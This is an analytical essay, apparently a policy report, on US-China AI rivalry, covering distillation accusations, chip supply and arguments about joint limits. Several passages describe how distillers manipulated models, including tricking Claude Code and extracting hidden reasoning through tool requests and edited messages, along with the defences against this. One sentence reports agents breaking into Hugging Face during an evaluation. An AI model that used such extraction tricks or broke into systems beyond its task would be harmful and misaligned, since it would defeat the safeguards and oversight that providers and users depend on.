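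Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens. That would cost $800,000 at $25 per million tokens, a typical American price, and would equal about 0.2% of the almost 15 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on this scale could not replace the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from ordinary text, but it could help a great deal in the later stages, when the model learns to reason, write programs and use tools from far fewer examples.

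### The accusation against six Chinese companies

American officials had complained about distillation since DeepSeek released R1, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

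The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three US agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

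According to the agencies, the companies got around the ban on Chinese customers by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations" and through services that combine many companies' models and hide who is asking. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, which costs less than paying by the token. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

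China's foreign ministry urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese examples, AFP reported in July (*Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

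Earlier, after Kratsios's accusation, Randy Xia of Moonshot pointed out that Anthropic had released Fable on 1 July and Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 15 July. He joked that building a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

Xia's argument counts against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable, but Moonshot could have finished the long first stage of training earlier and added Fable's answers in the last weeks. His starting date is also doubtful. Anthropic had offered its most advanced models before the US government restricted them in June, so 1 July was probably the date of Fable's return rather than its first release. Several AI researchers also rejected Kratsios's claim, because he had shown no evidence and K3 contained technical innovations of its own (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’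 by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The dates in the agencies' document are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but then the period is wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free, among the models Moonshot distilled.

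Chinese documents provide better evidence that distillation is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 of them, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements, and found that the practice had spread from universities into commercial development. Companies were writing software to automate distillation and employing people to prepare the material, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026). The review does not measure how much better the resulting models are.

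Other analysts credit efficiency. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Fortune that Chinese laboratories lacked the compute for wasteful methods, so they found algorithms that cut the complexity of attention's calculations "by an order of magnitude". The same article, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), quotes a co-founder of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI. He found that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American models, which still did better on the hardest tasks.

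Efficiency and distillation explain different advances, so both camps can be right. A model's answers do not show how it was built, so a lab could not have produced Kimi Linear by questioning Claude. More efficient attention also does not teach a model to debug software. The agencies' word "core" is therefore too strong. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made a more defensible claim, quoted in the online law and security journal Just Security, that distillation is part of the reason for China's rapid progress. DeepSeek's case also suggests that distillation has limits. Liang told investors that half of his core researchers were labelling data, and a company that could get all the examples it needed from Claude would be unlikely to use its best people that way.

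### Restricting access to the models

The US government has tried to control access to models as well as chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, from its Mythos and Fable lines, to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). The apparent reason for the order was cybersecurity, as a preview of Anthropic's strongest model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

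The worldwide withdrawal is over. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models, and Fable 5.2 was the best model on public sale in early December. The department may have lifted the order or granted a licence broad enough to cover ordinary customers. The change makes little legal difference to Chinese laboratories, because Anthropic's own rules already excluded them, and their access depends on whether Anthropic can recognise them.

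American companies have become better at limiting distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported on 12 October that new methods seemed to have reduced the data that distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported the company's estimate that distillers now extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

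OpenAI had a similar problem. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into repeating their hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. On 20 November the company set out its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

O'Shei describes two of these defences. Software now scans what a model sends to outside tools, because a model could otherwise write its reasoning into a tool request, where the user could read it. OpenAI's system also ties each piece of hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a user edits an earlier message, the system deletes the reasoning that followed, so the user cannot ask the model to reveal it in a different context. On OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning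 succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reported that these were averages. At those rates, an attacker who needed about two attempts per success would now need about 500, until someone finds a better attack.

These defences have drawbacks. Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a Senate committee in April that AI companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access (Toner (2026)). O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning because users pay for it and it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. The American agencies also advised companies to subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers, but an honest customer wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing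 why.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called distillation a problem with a technical solution (Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026)). A solution at one company doesn't stop distillers from switching to another company's model, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about distillation attempts (Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*). None of these measures stops a distiller from learning from final answers, which companies have to show their customers.

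Some skills already seem harder to copy. British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 recent flaws in a web browser's engine, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The best closed models managed it on about 20. Safeguards may explain some of the gap, since the testers had switched them off in the American models, whereas a distiller has to get past them. Moonshot may also have put less work into hacking. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling this skill from American models. If that is true, the safeguards were not a complete barrier.

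The new defences will give better evidence about distillation than the accusations have. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that was about three months behind in December, reached users on 23 October, so Moonshot must have done most of the model's training before the new defences could have had much effect. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese models released in 2027 should fall further behind. The rule on remote access will take effect at about the same time and could also widen the gap, so the fairest comparison will be between laboratories that rent a lot of compute abroad and those that do not.

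### Strategy or necessity

Not all Chinese laboratories chose to follow. Yao said that Chinese teams improve on proven methods with "very few GPUs and very high efficiency", but he thought the main open question was whether they could lead a new paradigm. Lin's team had little compute left to look for one. Tang Jie expected a new paradigm in 2026 and said his company was working hard to be the one to find it, though he admitted it might not succeed.

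Chinese companies have little alternative to following because they have less compute. A company with 10 units of compute cannot run experiments that need 90. If breakthroughs came at random in proportion to the compute each side used to look for them, a side with a tenth of the other's compute would find the next one first about one time in eleven. It does better to wait, copy, and use its compute on a few unusual ideas.

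Liang told investors that DeepSeek builds its models for its own use first, because a model that speeds up its research is the fastest route to AGI. It treats customers as secondary. He wants to solve continual learning before anything else, and he said that nobody in the world has yet found a method that really works, which leaves DeepSeek with no one to follow on that problem.

DeepSeek both follows and explores. It followed OpenAI to reasoning models, developed its own improvements to attention, and now hopes to achieve continual learning through research that depends more on ideas than on chips. This makes sense for a laboratory short of compute, which can copy methods that took a lot of compute to discover and do its own research where experiments need less. Followers with more chips might behave the same way. China's internet companies applied American methods in the 2010s, when they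 could buy any chip they wanted, so habit and profit may keep some of them following after the shortage ends.

### If AI does the research

The main argument that fast following will stop working concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Goujon and Reynolds of Rhodium Group treat it as a spectrum. Laboratories have used AI for years to write code and tune chips, while "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people, is not yet possible but may be near. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls argue that the United States has a limited time to use its lead in compute before full self-improvement arrives. Jensen Huang and his allies regard self-improvement as another ordinary step in AI development.

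The argument has four premises:

1. AI will be able to do most of the work of AI research, including having the ideas.
2. Each improvement will speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.
3. The speed of research will then depend on compute, because both the AI researchers and their experiments run on chips.
4. The leader will be able to keep its results to itself long enough for this to matter.

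In a simple model, a laboratory's ability A grows at the rate r × A^p, where r depends on its compute and p measures how strongly ability feeds back into research after allowing for the growing difficulty of further progress. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a tenfold compute advantage makes the leader's r roughly three times the follower's. If both start from the same point and the follower copies nothing, the follower then takes about three times as long to reach any given level, whatever p is.

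The effect of that delay depends on p. When p is 0.5, the leader's ability eventually settles at nine times the follower's. When p is 1 or more, the ratio grows without limit. Nobody knows the true value of p, and it probably changes as AI takes over more of the work. Faster research would also make a constant lag more serious. If AI made research ten times as fast, a follower three months behind would be missing the equivalent of 30 months of progress at today's speed.

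Yao objects that self-improvement is already under way and gradual. By his account, Claude had written 95% of the code for its own programming tool by January 2026, and the company Cursor was retraining its models on new user data every few hours. He expected "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap". Lin saw even ChatGPT as linear progress that the public experienced as a jump. Yao and Lin build models themselves, but their observations bear mainly on whether there will be a single dramatic moment, and a lead can also compound gradually. Gradual change does give the follower more time to notice a new method and copy it.

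Liang's view that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips contradicts the third premise. It is plausible as long as people come up with the ideas. If AI comes up with them, each idea uses compute, and a laboratory with ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers. Ideas also need testing on large models before anyone can rely on them. His argument therefore weakens as the first premise becomes true.

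The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Ideas leak from AI laboratories through papers, products and people who change jobs, as Yao did when he moved from OpenAI to Tencent. CNAS also lists industrial espionage among China's ways of catching up. A laboratory that kept its best model for internal research would close some of these channels, since outsiders could not distil it, but it would give up revenue that it needs for chips. A leader could compromise by selling an older model and using its newest one for research, and American laboratories already have stronger models than those they sell. The follower would then be copying an outdated model.

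Physical experiments would slow both sides. Lin pointed out that AI for drug development still has to wait for laboratory work, so a country with faster AI research would not automatically be ahead in medicine or manufacturing. Tang questioned how long current methods would keep producing gains, and said that further reinforcement learning still helped, but not by much. If that is true of AI research in general, p is low and a lead does not keep growing on its own.

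The follower's position depends on how quickly methods spread compared with how quickly research speeds up. At present methods take months to spread and research speeds up gradually, so following works. It would stop working if a leader used its internal models to make a year's progress in a month or two and published nothing. Compute would then be worth about as much as the last row of the table suggests, or more.

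Liang accepts much of the argument that his company will lose. In Momentum Works' translation of the investor meeting, he said he was now quite certain that DeepSeek needs AI to help it build AGI. Its models do not yet work on their own, but he found them very useful alongside people. He wants each new model to speed up work on the next. He thinks general intelligence would come easily once continual learning was solved, while building it by hand is slow and labour-intensive.

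Anthropic expects to run this same loop on many more chips. DeepSeek's plan could still keep it close to American laboratories if continual learning turns out to depend on an idea that a small team can find and test with little compute. But DeepSeek has published most of its important methods. If it found continual learning first and published the method, American laboratories could copy it within months and run it on far more compute.

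## Whether scarcity leads to fatalism or self-reliance

Fatalism means believing that the outcome is fixed whatever one does, and making less effort as a result. A pessimistic forecast alone is not fatalism. Lin Junyang gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the world while he ran a team that was trying to lead it. People who expect to be second may also respond with realism, trying anyway because second place is worth having or the forecast may be wrong. Or they may respond with patience, expecting the gap to close later and making sacrifices now to prepare for that.

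### What each attitude predicts

| | Fatalism | Realism | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Falls even when there is something worth buying | Rises as far as chips and money allow | Goes into things that pay off late, such as chip factories |
| Hiring | Researchers leave the field and laboratories stop replacing them | Laboratories fight to keep their best people | Companies train people for skills they will need later |
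| Research aims | Laboratories give up frontier models | Laboratories copy what works and look for cheap ideas of their own | Laboratories put off the largest runs and adapt their models to domestic chips |
| Chip policy | The state has no reason to pay for a domestic industry | The state lets companies buy every foreign chip on offer | The state refuses some foreign chips so that domestic makers have customers |

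Decisions that companies and officials were still free to make are better evidence than spending alone, because a company that cannot buy chips spends less whatever it believes. Chip policy distinguishes realism from patience most clearly.

### Investment by Chinese companies

DeepSeek's funding round of more than 50 billion yuan is hard to reconcile with fatalism. Liang Wenfeng put in 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of his own money while telling investors that the company was more than a year behind. The other investors' money is weaker evidence, since they could profit from a company that sells cheap AI and never leads.

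In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, Chris McGuire calculated that US cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine to one by 2027, with Chinese spending roughly flat. Flat spending is consistent with either fatalism or a shortage of chips to buy, and McGuire attributes it to the shortage.

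Events in 2026 support him. By August Huawei had sold out of its Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip of 2025 (Amanda Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). In early November, before the remote-access rule, Chinese companies were scrambling for computing capacity abroad.

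Some Chinese AI companies were also turning customers away. Zhipu cut sales of its programming subscription to 20% of their earlier level in January 2026 and refunded some users in April, according to Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao chatbot during the Spring Festival to save chips. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, blamed the shortage on AI agents, which use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. A company with more demand than it can serve has good commercial reasons to buy chips even if it never expects to have the best model. Much of this investment is therefore evidence that companies haven't given up on AI, but not necessarily that they are trying to reach AGI.

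### Beijing's refusal of American chips

The Chinese government has been much less eager for American chips than Chinese companies have. It discouraged purchases of the H20 in the summer of 2025, and that September it barred the big technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. The ban covered the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip for the Chinese market, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

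The pattern continued when Washington offered a better chip. In May 2026 US officials approved sales of the H200 to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled while the buyers waited for Beijing's permission, according to the news site Forkast. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) noted that they still did not have it in June. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Tian and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 5 November that Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China.

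An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the shipment was equivalent to 600,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, will equal about 880,000. Beijing was therefore delaying the equivalent of two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year, in chips with better memory and far better software.

McGuire thought in 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. The H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, so if he was right, Beijing should have welcomed it, unless it was holding out for something better still. According to the Washington Examiner piece, China would gladly import the B30A, which domestic makers cannot yet match. A simpler explanation is that Beijing wanted to keep customers for Huawei, which is consistent with patience.

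Refusing chips was also a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad. Data centres outside China supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research. The November rule puts much of that supply at risk, so refusing chips is now a bigger sacrifice. If Nvidia resumes shipments and Beijing still blocks them, that would be much stronger evidence of patience than anything it did while Chinese companies could rent chips abroad.

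Beijing has taken a similar approach to capital. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that China planned to require its leading AI companies to get government approval before taking American money, though no official confirmed it (The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*). That would make it harder for start-ups to raise money for chips, so a government in a hurry to reach AGI would be unlikely to do it unless it was confident that Chinese investors would fill the gap.

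### What Huawei's chips can do

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as the H100 from 2022, according to Epoch AI. It comes in two versions with the same processor and different memory. The 950PR uses cheaper, slower memory and is meant for the stage when the model reads the user's text. The 950DT has faster memory for generating the answer.

On paper, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's 950 at arithmetic but only twice as fast as the 950DT at reading memory. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and the B300 costs $40,000, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei's chips are therefore much closer substitutes for Nvidia's in serving users than in training.

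Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. When Huawei announced its roadmap in September 2025, it projected that the system would beat Nvidia's NVL144 in compute, memory and bandwidth (Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025)). The projection may well be right, but it compares a system of over 8,000 chips with a rack of 72.

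At half an H100 per chip, one SuperPoD is worth about 4,100 H100s. A training run of 10^26 operations would take roughly two years on one SuperPoD and about three months on a cluster of seven or eight. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026, enough for about five clusters of that size if nobody used the chips for anything else and they worked as well as Nvidia's.

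### How many chips Huawei can make

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips, by the US government's internal count, to more than 700,000 when analysts included dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, before the controls stopped it. A 910C chip contains two dies, so those would be enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs.

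| Source of estimate | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's own expectation, as reported by the Wall Street Journal | – | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's later figure for 2025 equals the number McGuire considered implausibly high, so critics of Huawei probably undercounted its chips. The higher count makes little difference to the comparison with Nvidia. In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei makes about 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and in his median case, less than 3%. Epoch AI counts 50% more chips than his median case and still puts the figure under 4%. The upper end of its confidence interval is only 6%.

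As a rough check, Huawei's revenue forecast of $12 billion divided by 1.5 million chips is $8,000 per chip, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Either most of the chips are much cheaper than a 950DT or Huawei will sell fewer than it makes. Huawei said in September 2026 that it could not meet domestic demand and was limiting exports, Reuters reported (Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026)).

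The immediate limit on supply is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the US restricted exports in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. It estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the total are 950PRs, which Huawei designed to work without it.

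Making the processors is difficult too. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and is running at 98% of capacity. Defects are spread fairly evenly over a silicon wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. Huawei therefore probably gave the 950 smaller dies than the 910C to get more working chips from each wafer. According to McGuire's reading of Huawei's roadmap, the smaller dies made the 950 slower than the 910C at raw arithmetic.

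Epoch AI expects the main limit on Huawei's computing output to start shifting from memory to the weakness of its chips by 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s that year, around 1% of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million in 2030, still fewer than the roughly 23 million Nvidia will make in 2026. Waiting for domestic chips to improve would therefore work only if the race to AGI is still open well into the 2030s.

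### Training on Ascend chips

DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames the software. Programmers use CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, to divide work among chips and keep them in use, but it is years behind CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs and badly documented. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100 in practice, although the two chips have similar specifications.

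The network is another obstacle. In a Huawei SuperPoD, 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod, and eight pods form the system. Neighbouring chips have fast links, but data crossing the system passes through shared connections that can become congested. Nvidia's 72-chip racks let every chip communicate with every other at full speed. Mixture-of-experts models suit Huawei's layout better than most other models do, because their separate blocks can sit on different chips and exchange very small messages. DeepSeek and Moonshot both build such models.

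Developers have trained models on Ascend chips at a smaller scale. DeepSeek-R1-Safe used 1,000 of them, according to *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, though the name suggests a modified version of R1 rather than a model trained from scratch. A harder test will be DeepSeek's V5 model, which the company plans to train mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Levi Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. But buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

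If the training run succeeds, the benefit could spread beyond DeepSeek. Nvidia's software improved partly because the best laboratories kept finding its faults. Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei's software, and Epoch AI thinks they may share more about their models with Huawei than American laboratories do with Nvidia. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, as realists would.

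### Reactions to the November rule

China's foreign and commerce ministries both responded on 17 November, the day after the US Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry asked for a return to consultation and said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). It also complained that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Neither ministry announced a specific measure that day. They evidently thought American policy was still open to bargaining.

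Companies were gloomier. Tencent said it might take longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model, and its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". On 19 November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Alibaba expects cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). That it expects a recovery suggests Alibaba is not fatalistic.

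Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-East Asia, according to Benjamin Ho of the bank Maybank. Kok and colleagues also cite an IFP projection, made before the rule, that the compute Chinese firms could rent abroad would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That growth alone is twice Huawei's output for 2026, so domestic chips could not soon replace it.

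Ho expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they may have to rent computing power from their larger rivals. The technology news site The Information reported that Moonshot had obtained the vast majority of its Nvidia compute from data centres abroad and has already dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to a summary in Michael Parekh's newsletter. That compute was vital to training Kimi K3, so Moonshot's success with few chips of its own depended partly on remote access.

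The same report, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, contains the most direct evidence of fatalism. A researcher at a leading Chinese technology company said that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether. He was one anonymous source, speaking within days of a shock, and he described something people were considering but had not done. The phrase "dire future" came from the reporters. If many researchers do leave in 2027, when the rule has taken full effect, that would be much better evidence.

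In an October discussion, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine if American companies stopped distillation completely. They did not account for the November rule, so they might expect a longer lag now. But a company nine months behind can still follow, and around the same time DeepSeek was planning to train its next model on Huawei chips.

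Some companies had already given up frontier training. In early 2025 Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI stopped training the largest models and moved staff into a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and its rival Baichuan turned to medical AI. In January 2026 GovCon Wire, a news site for US government contractors, wrote that the controls had discouraged many Chinese companies from pursuing cutting-edge AI. But 01.AI and Baichuan also faced Chinese rivals with far more money, and their people and customers mostly stayed in the industry. When weak companies leave and their staff join stronger ones, the country's effort becomes more concentrated without necessarily shrinking, which is what Liang Wenfeng had hoped for.

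### Whether Beijing would have built its own chips anyway

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, credits Washington with Chinese self-reliance. In an October interview, he asked New York Times reporters to thank Donald Trump, whose first administration had tried to cut Huawei off from advanced chips. *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) summarises the interview, in which Ren also predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips. Huawei now spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development. Ren has an interest in persuading Americans that their controls have failed.

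*Backfire* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, also argues that the controls sped up Huawei's innovation and hurt American companies, because US officials underestimated how much Beijing would support Huawei and how well Huawei could replace American parts. According to *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, China's big increase in semiconductor investment came after the AI chip controls began.

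Beijing was trying to build up China's chip industry before Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American parts in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in 2019. In 2014 the State Council published guidelines for developing the industry, and the government set up a national investment fund for it, known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a target for China to supply 70% of its own core components and basic materials within ten years. Huawei released the first version of CANN, its AI software, in 2018, the year before it was blacklisted.

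The Big Fund's second phase, in 2019, had about 204 billion yuan, 1.5 times as much as the first. The third, in 2024, had about 344 billion, 1.7 times as much as the second. This modest acceleration doesn't prove much, because the fund is only part of the state's support and the second phase came after Washington's actions against ZTE and Huawei. Only the 2014 fund and the 2015 plan are clear evidence of what Beijing wanted before this pressure.

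The controls changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than that of the state. The state could subsidise Chinese chips, but Alibaba and ByteDance had little reason to buy them while they could buy Nvidia's. Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, by Wang's estimate, and in 2026 Jensen Huang put its share at zero. American controls pushed buyers towards Huawei, but so did Beijing's own bans.

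Other US controls had the opposite effect. Restrictions on lithography machines and memory are the main reason Huawei cannot make enough chips for its new customers. McGuire concludes that Huawei is falling further behind and that the controls are working. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* is more cautious and expects controls to slow Chinese efforts at best. This view fits the evidence better, because Chinese memory production is growing fast from a low base.

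If Washington had restricted only the chips, Huawei would have gained customers and kept the tools and memory it needed to supply them. If it had restricted only the tools and memory, Chinese companies would probably have kept buying from Nvidia for as long as Beijing let them.

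## Why a country that is behind might or might not want joint limits

A government that expects its companies to stay second can copy the leader, subsidise its own chipmakers and wait, as China has done. It can also try to slow the race through joint limits, which are rules that rival countries all accept on how capable AI may become, how quickly companies may improve it, or how much compute they may use for research. A shortage of compute gives Beijing reasons both to want such rules and to distrust them.

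### Why being behind might favour limits

The argument for limits starts from a forecast, such as Lin Junyang's 20%, that the trailing country will probably lose. The forecast isn't enough by itself, because the country has a reason to give something up only if it fears what would follow from losing. Liang Wenfeng thinks that AGI has no finishing line and that the leading models will end up nearly alike, and a government that agreed with him could come second without much loss.

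A country that is behind might want joint limits because it fears how the winner would use its lead. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic presents this as the good outcome, so a Chinese official who reads the paper has a concrete reason for that fear.

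A country that is behind might also fear that the winner will lose control of its own AI. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argues that the Communist Party cares most about staying in power, and that a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten its rule. The Party probably believes it can control Chinese laboratories, so on this view it worries more about an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The think tank is guessing at what Beijing believes, but the guess is more plausible because it doesn't depend on Chinese goodwill.

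The last premise is that the trailing country gives up less than the leader. Whether this is true depends on the kind of limit. Suppose American companies have 100 units of research compute, Chinese companies have 10, and Chinese models are three months behind.

| Limit that both countries accept | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | The gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model better than today's best | All further progress, at once | Nothing for three months | Models become equal |
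| The same wait before each new model may help with research | Some speed | Some speed | Roughly unchanged |
| Each country halves its research compute | 50 units | 5 units | Still ten to one in compute |
| Each country may use 10 units | 90 units | Nothing | Equal research compute |

A trailing country should therefore like ceilings and equal amounts, and a leader should prefer proportional cuts. "Slowing down" could mean any of these.

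Even the most generous limit in the table would leave China behind in deployment. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while companies continue to deploy their existing models, so the United States would keep its full compute advantage there. A Chinese negotiator who cares most about spreading AI through the economy might accept a research limit only in return for chips.

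### Why it might refuse

Limits can keep a country behind. A proportional cut does this openly, and a threshold can do it too if regulators set it just below what the leaders already have and let them keep what they have. Chinese companies also expect to have far more domestic compute in the 2030s than now, so an agreement that fixed each side's number of chips today would lock in their current disadvantage. A ceiling on models alone would instead help them by giving Huawei more time to catch up.

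The country that proposes the limits may also look like a monopolist. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Karpf was writing about whether the American industry should regulate itself, but Beijing has more reason to be suspicious because Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls against China. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". A self-interested proposal can still be right, but the trailing side will want evidence that the proposer is giving something up.

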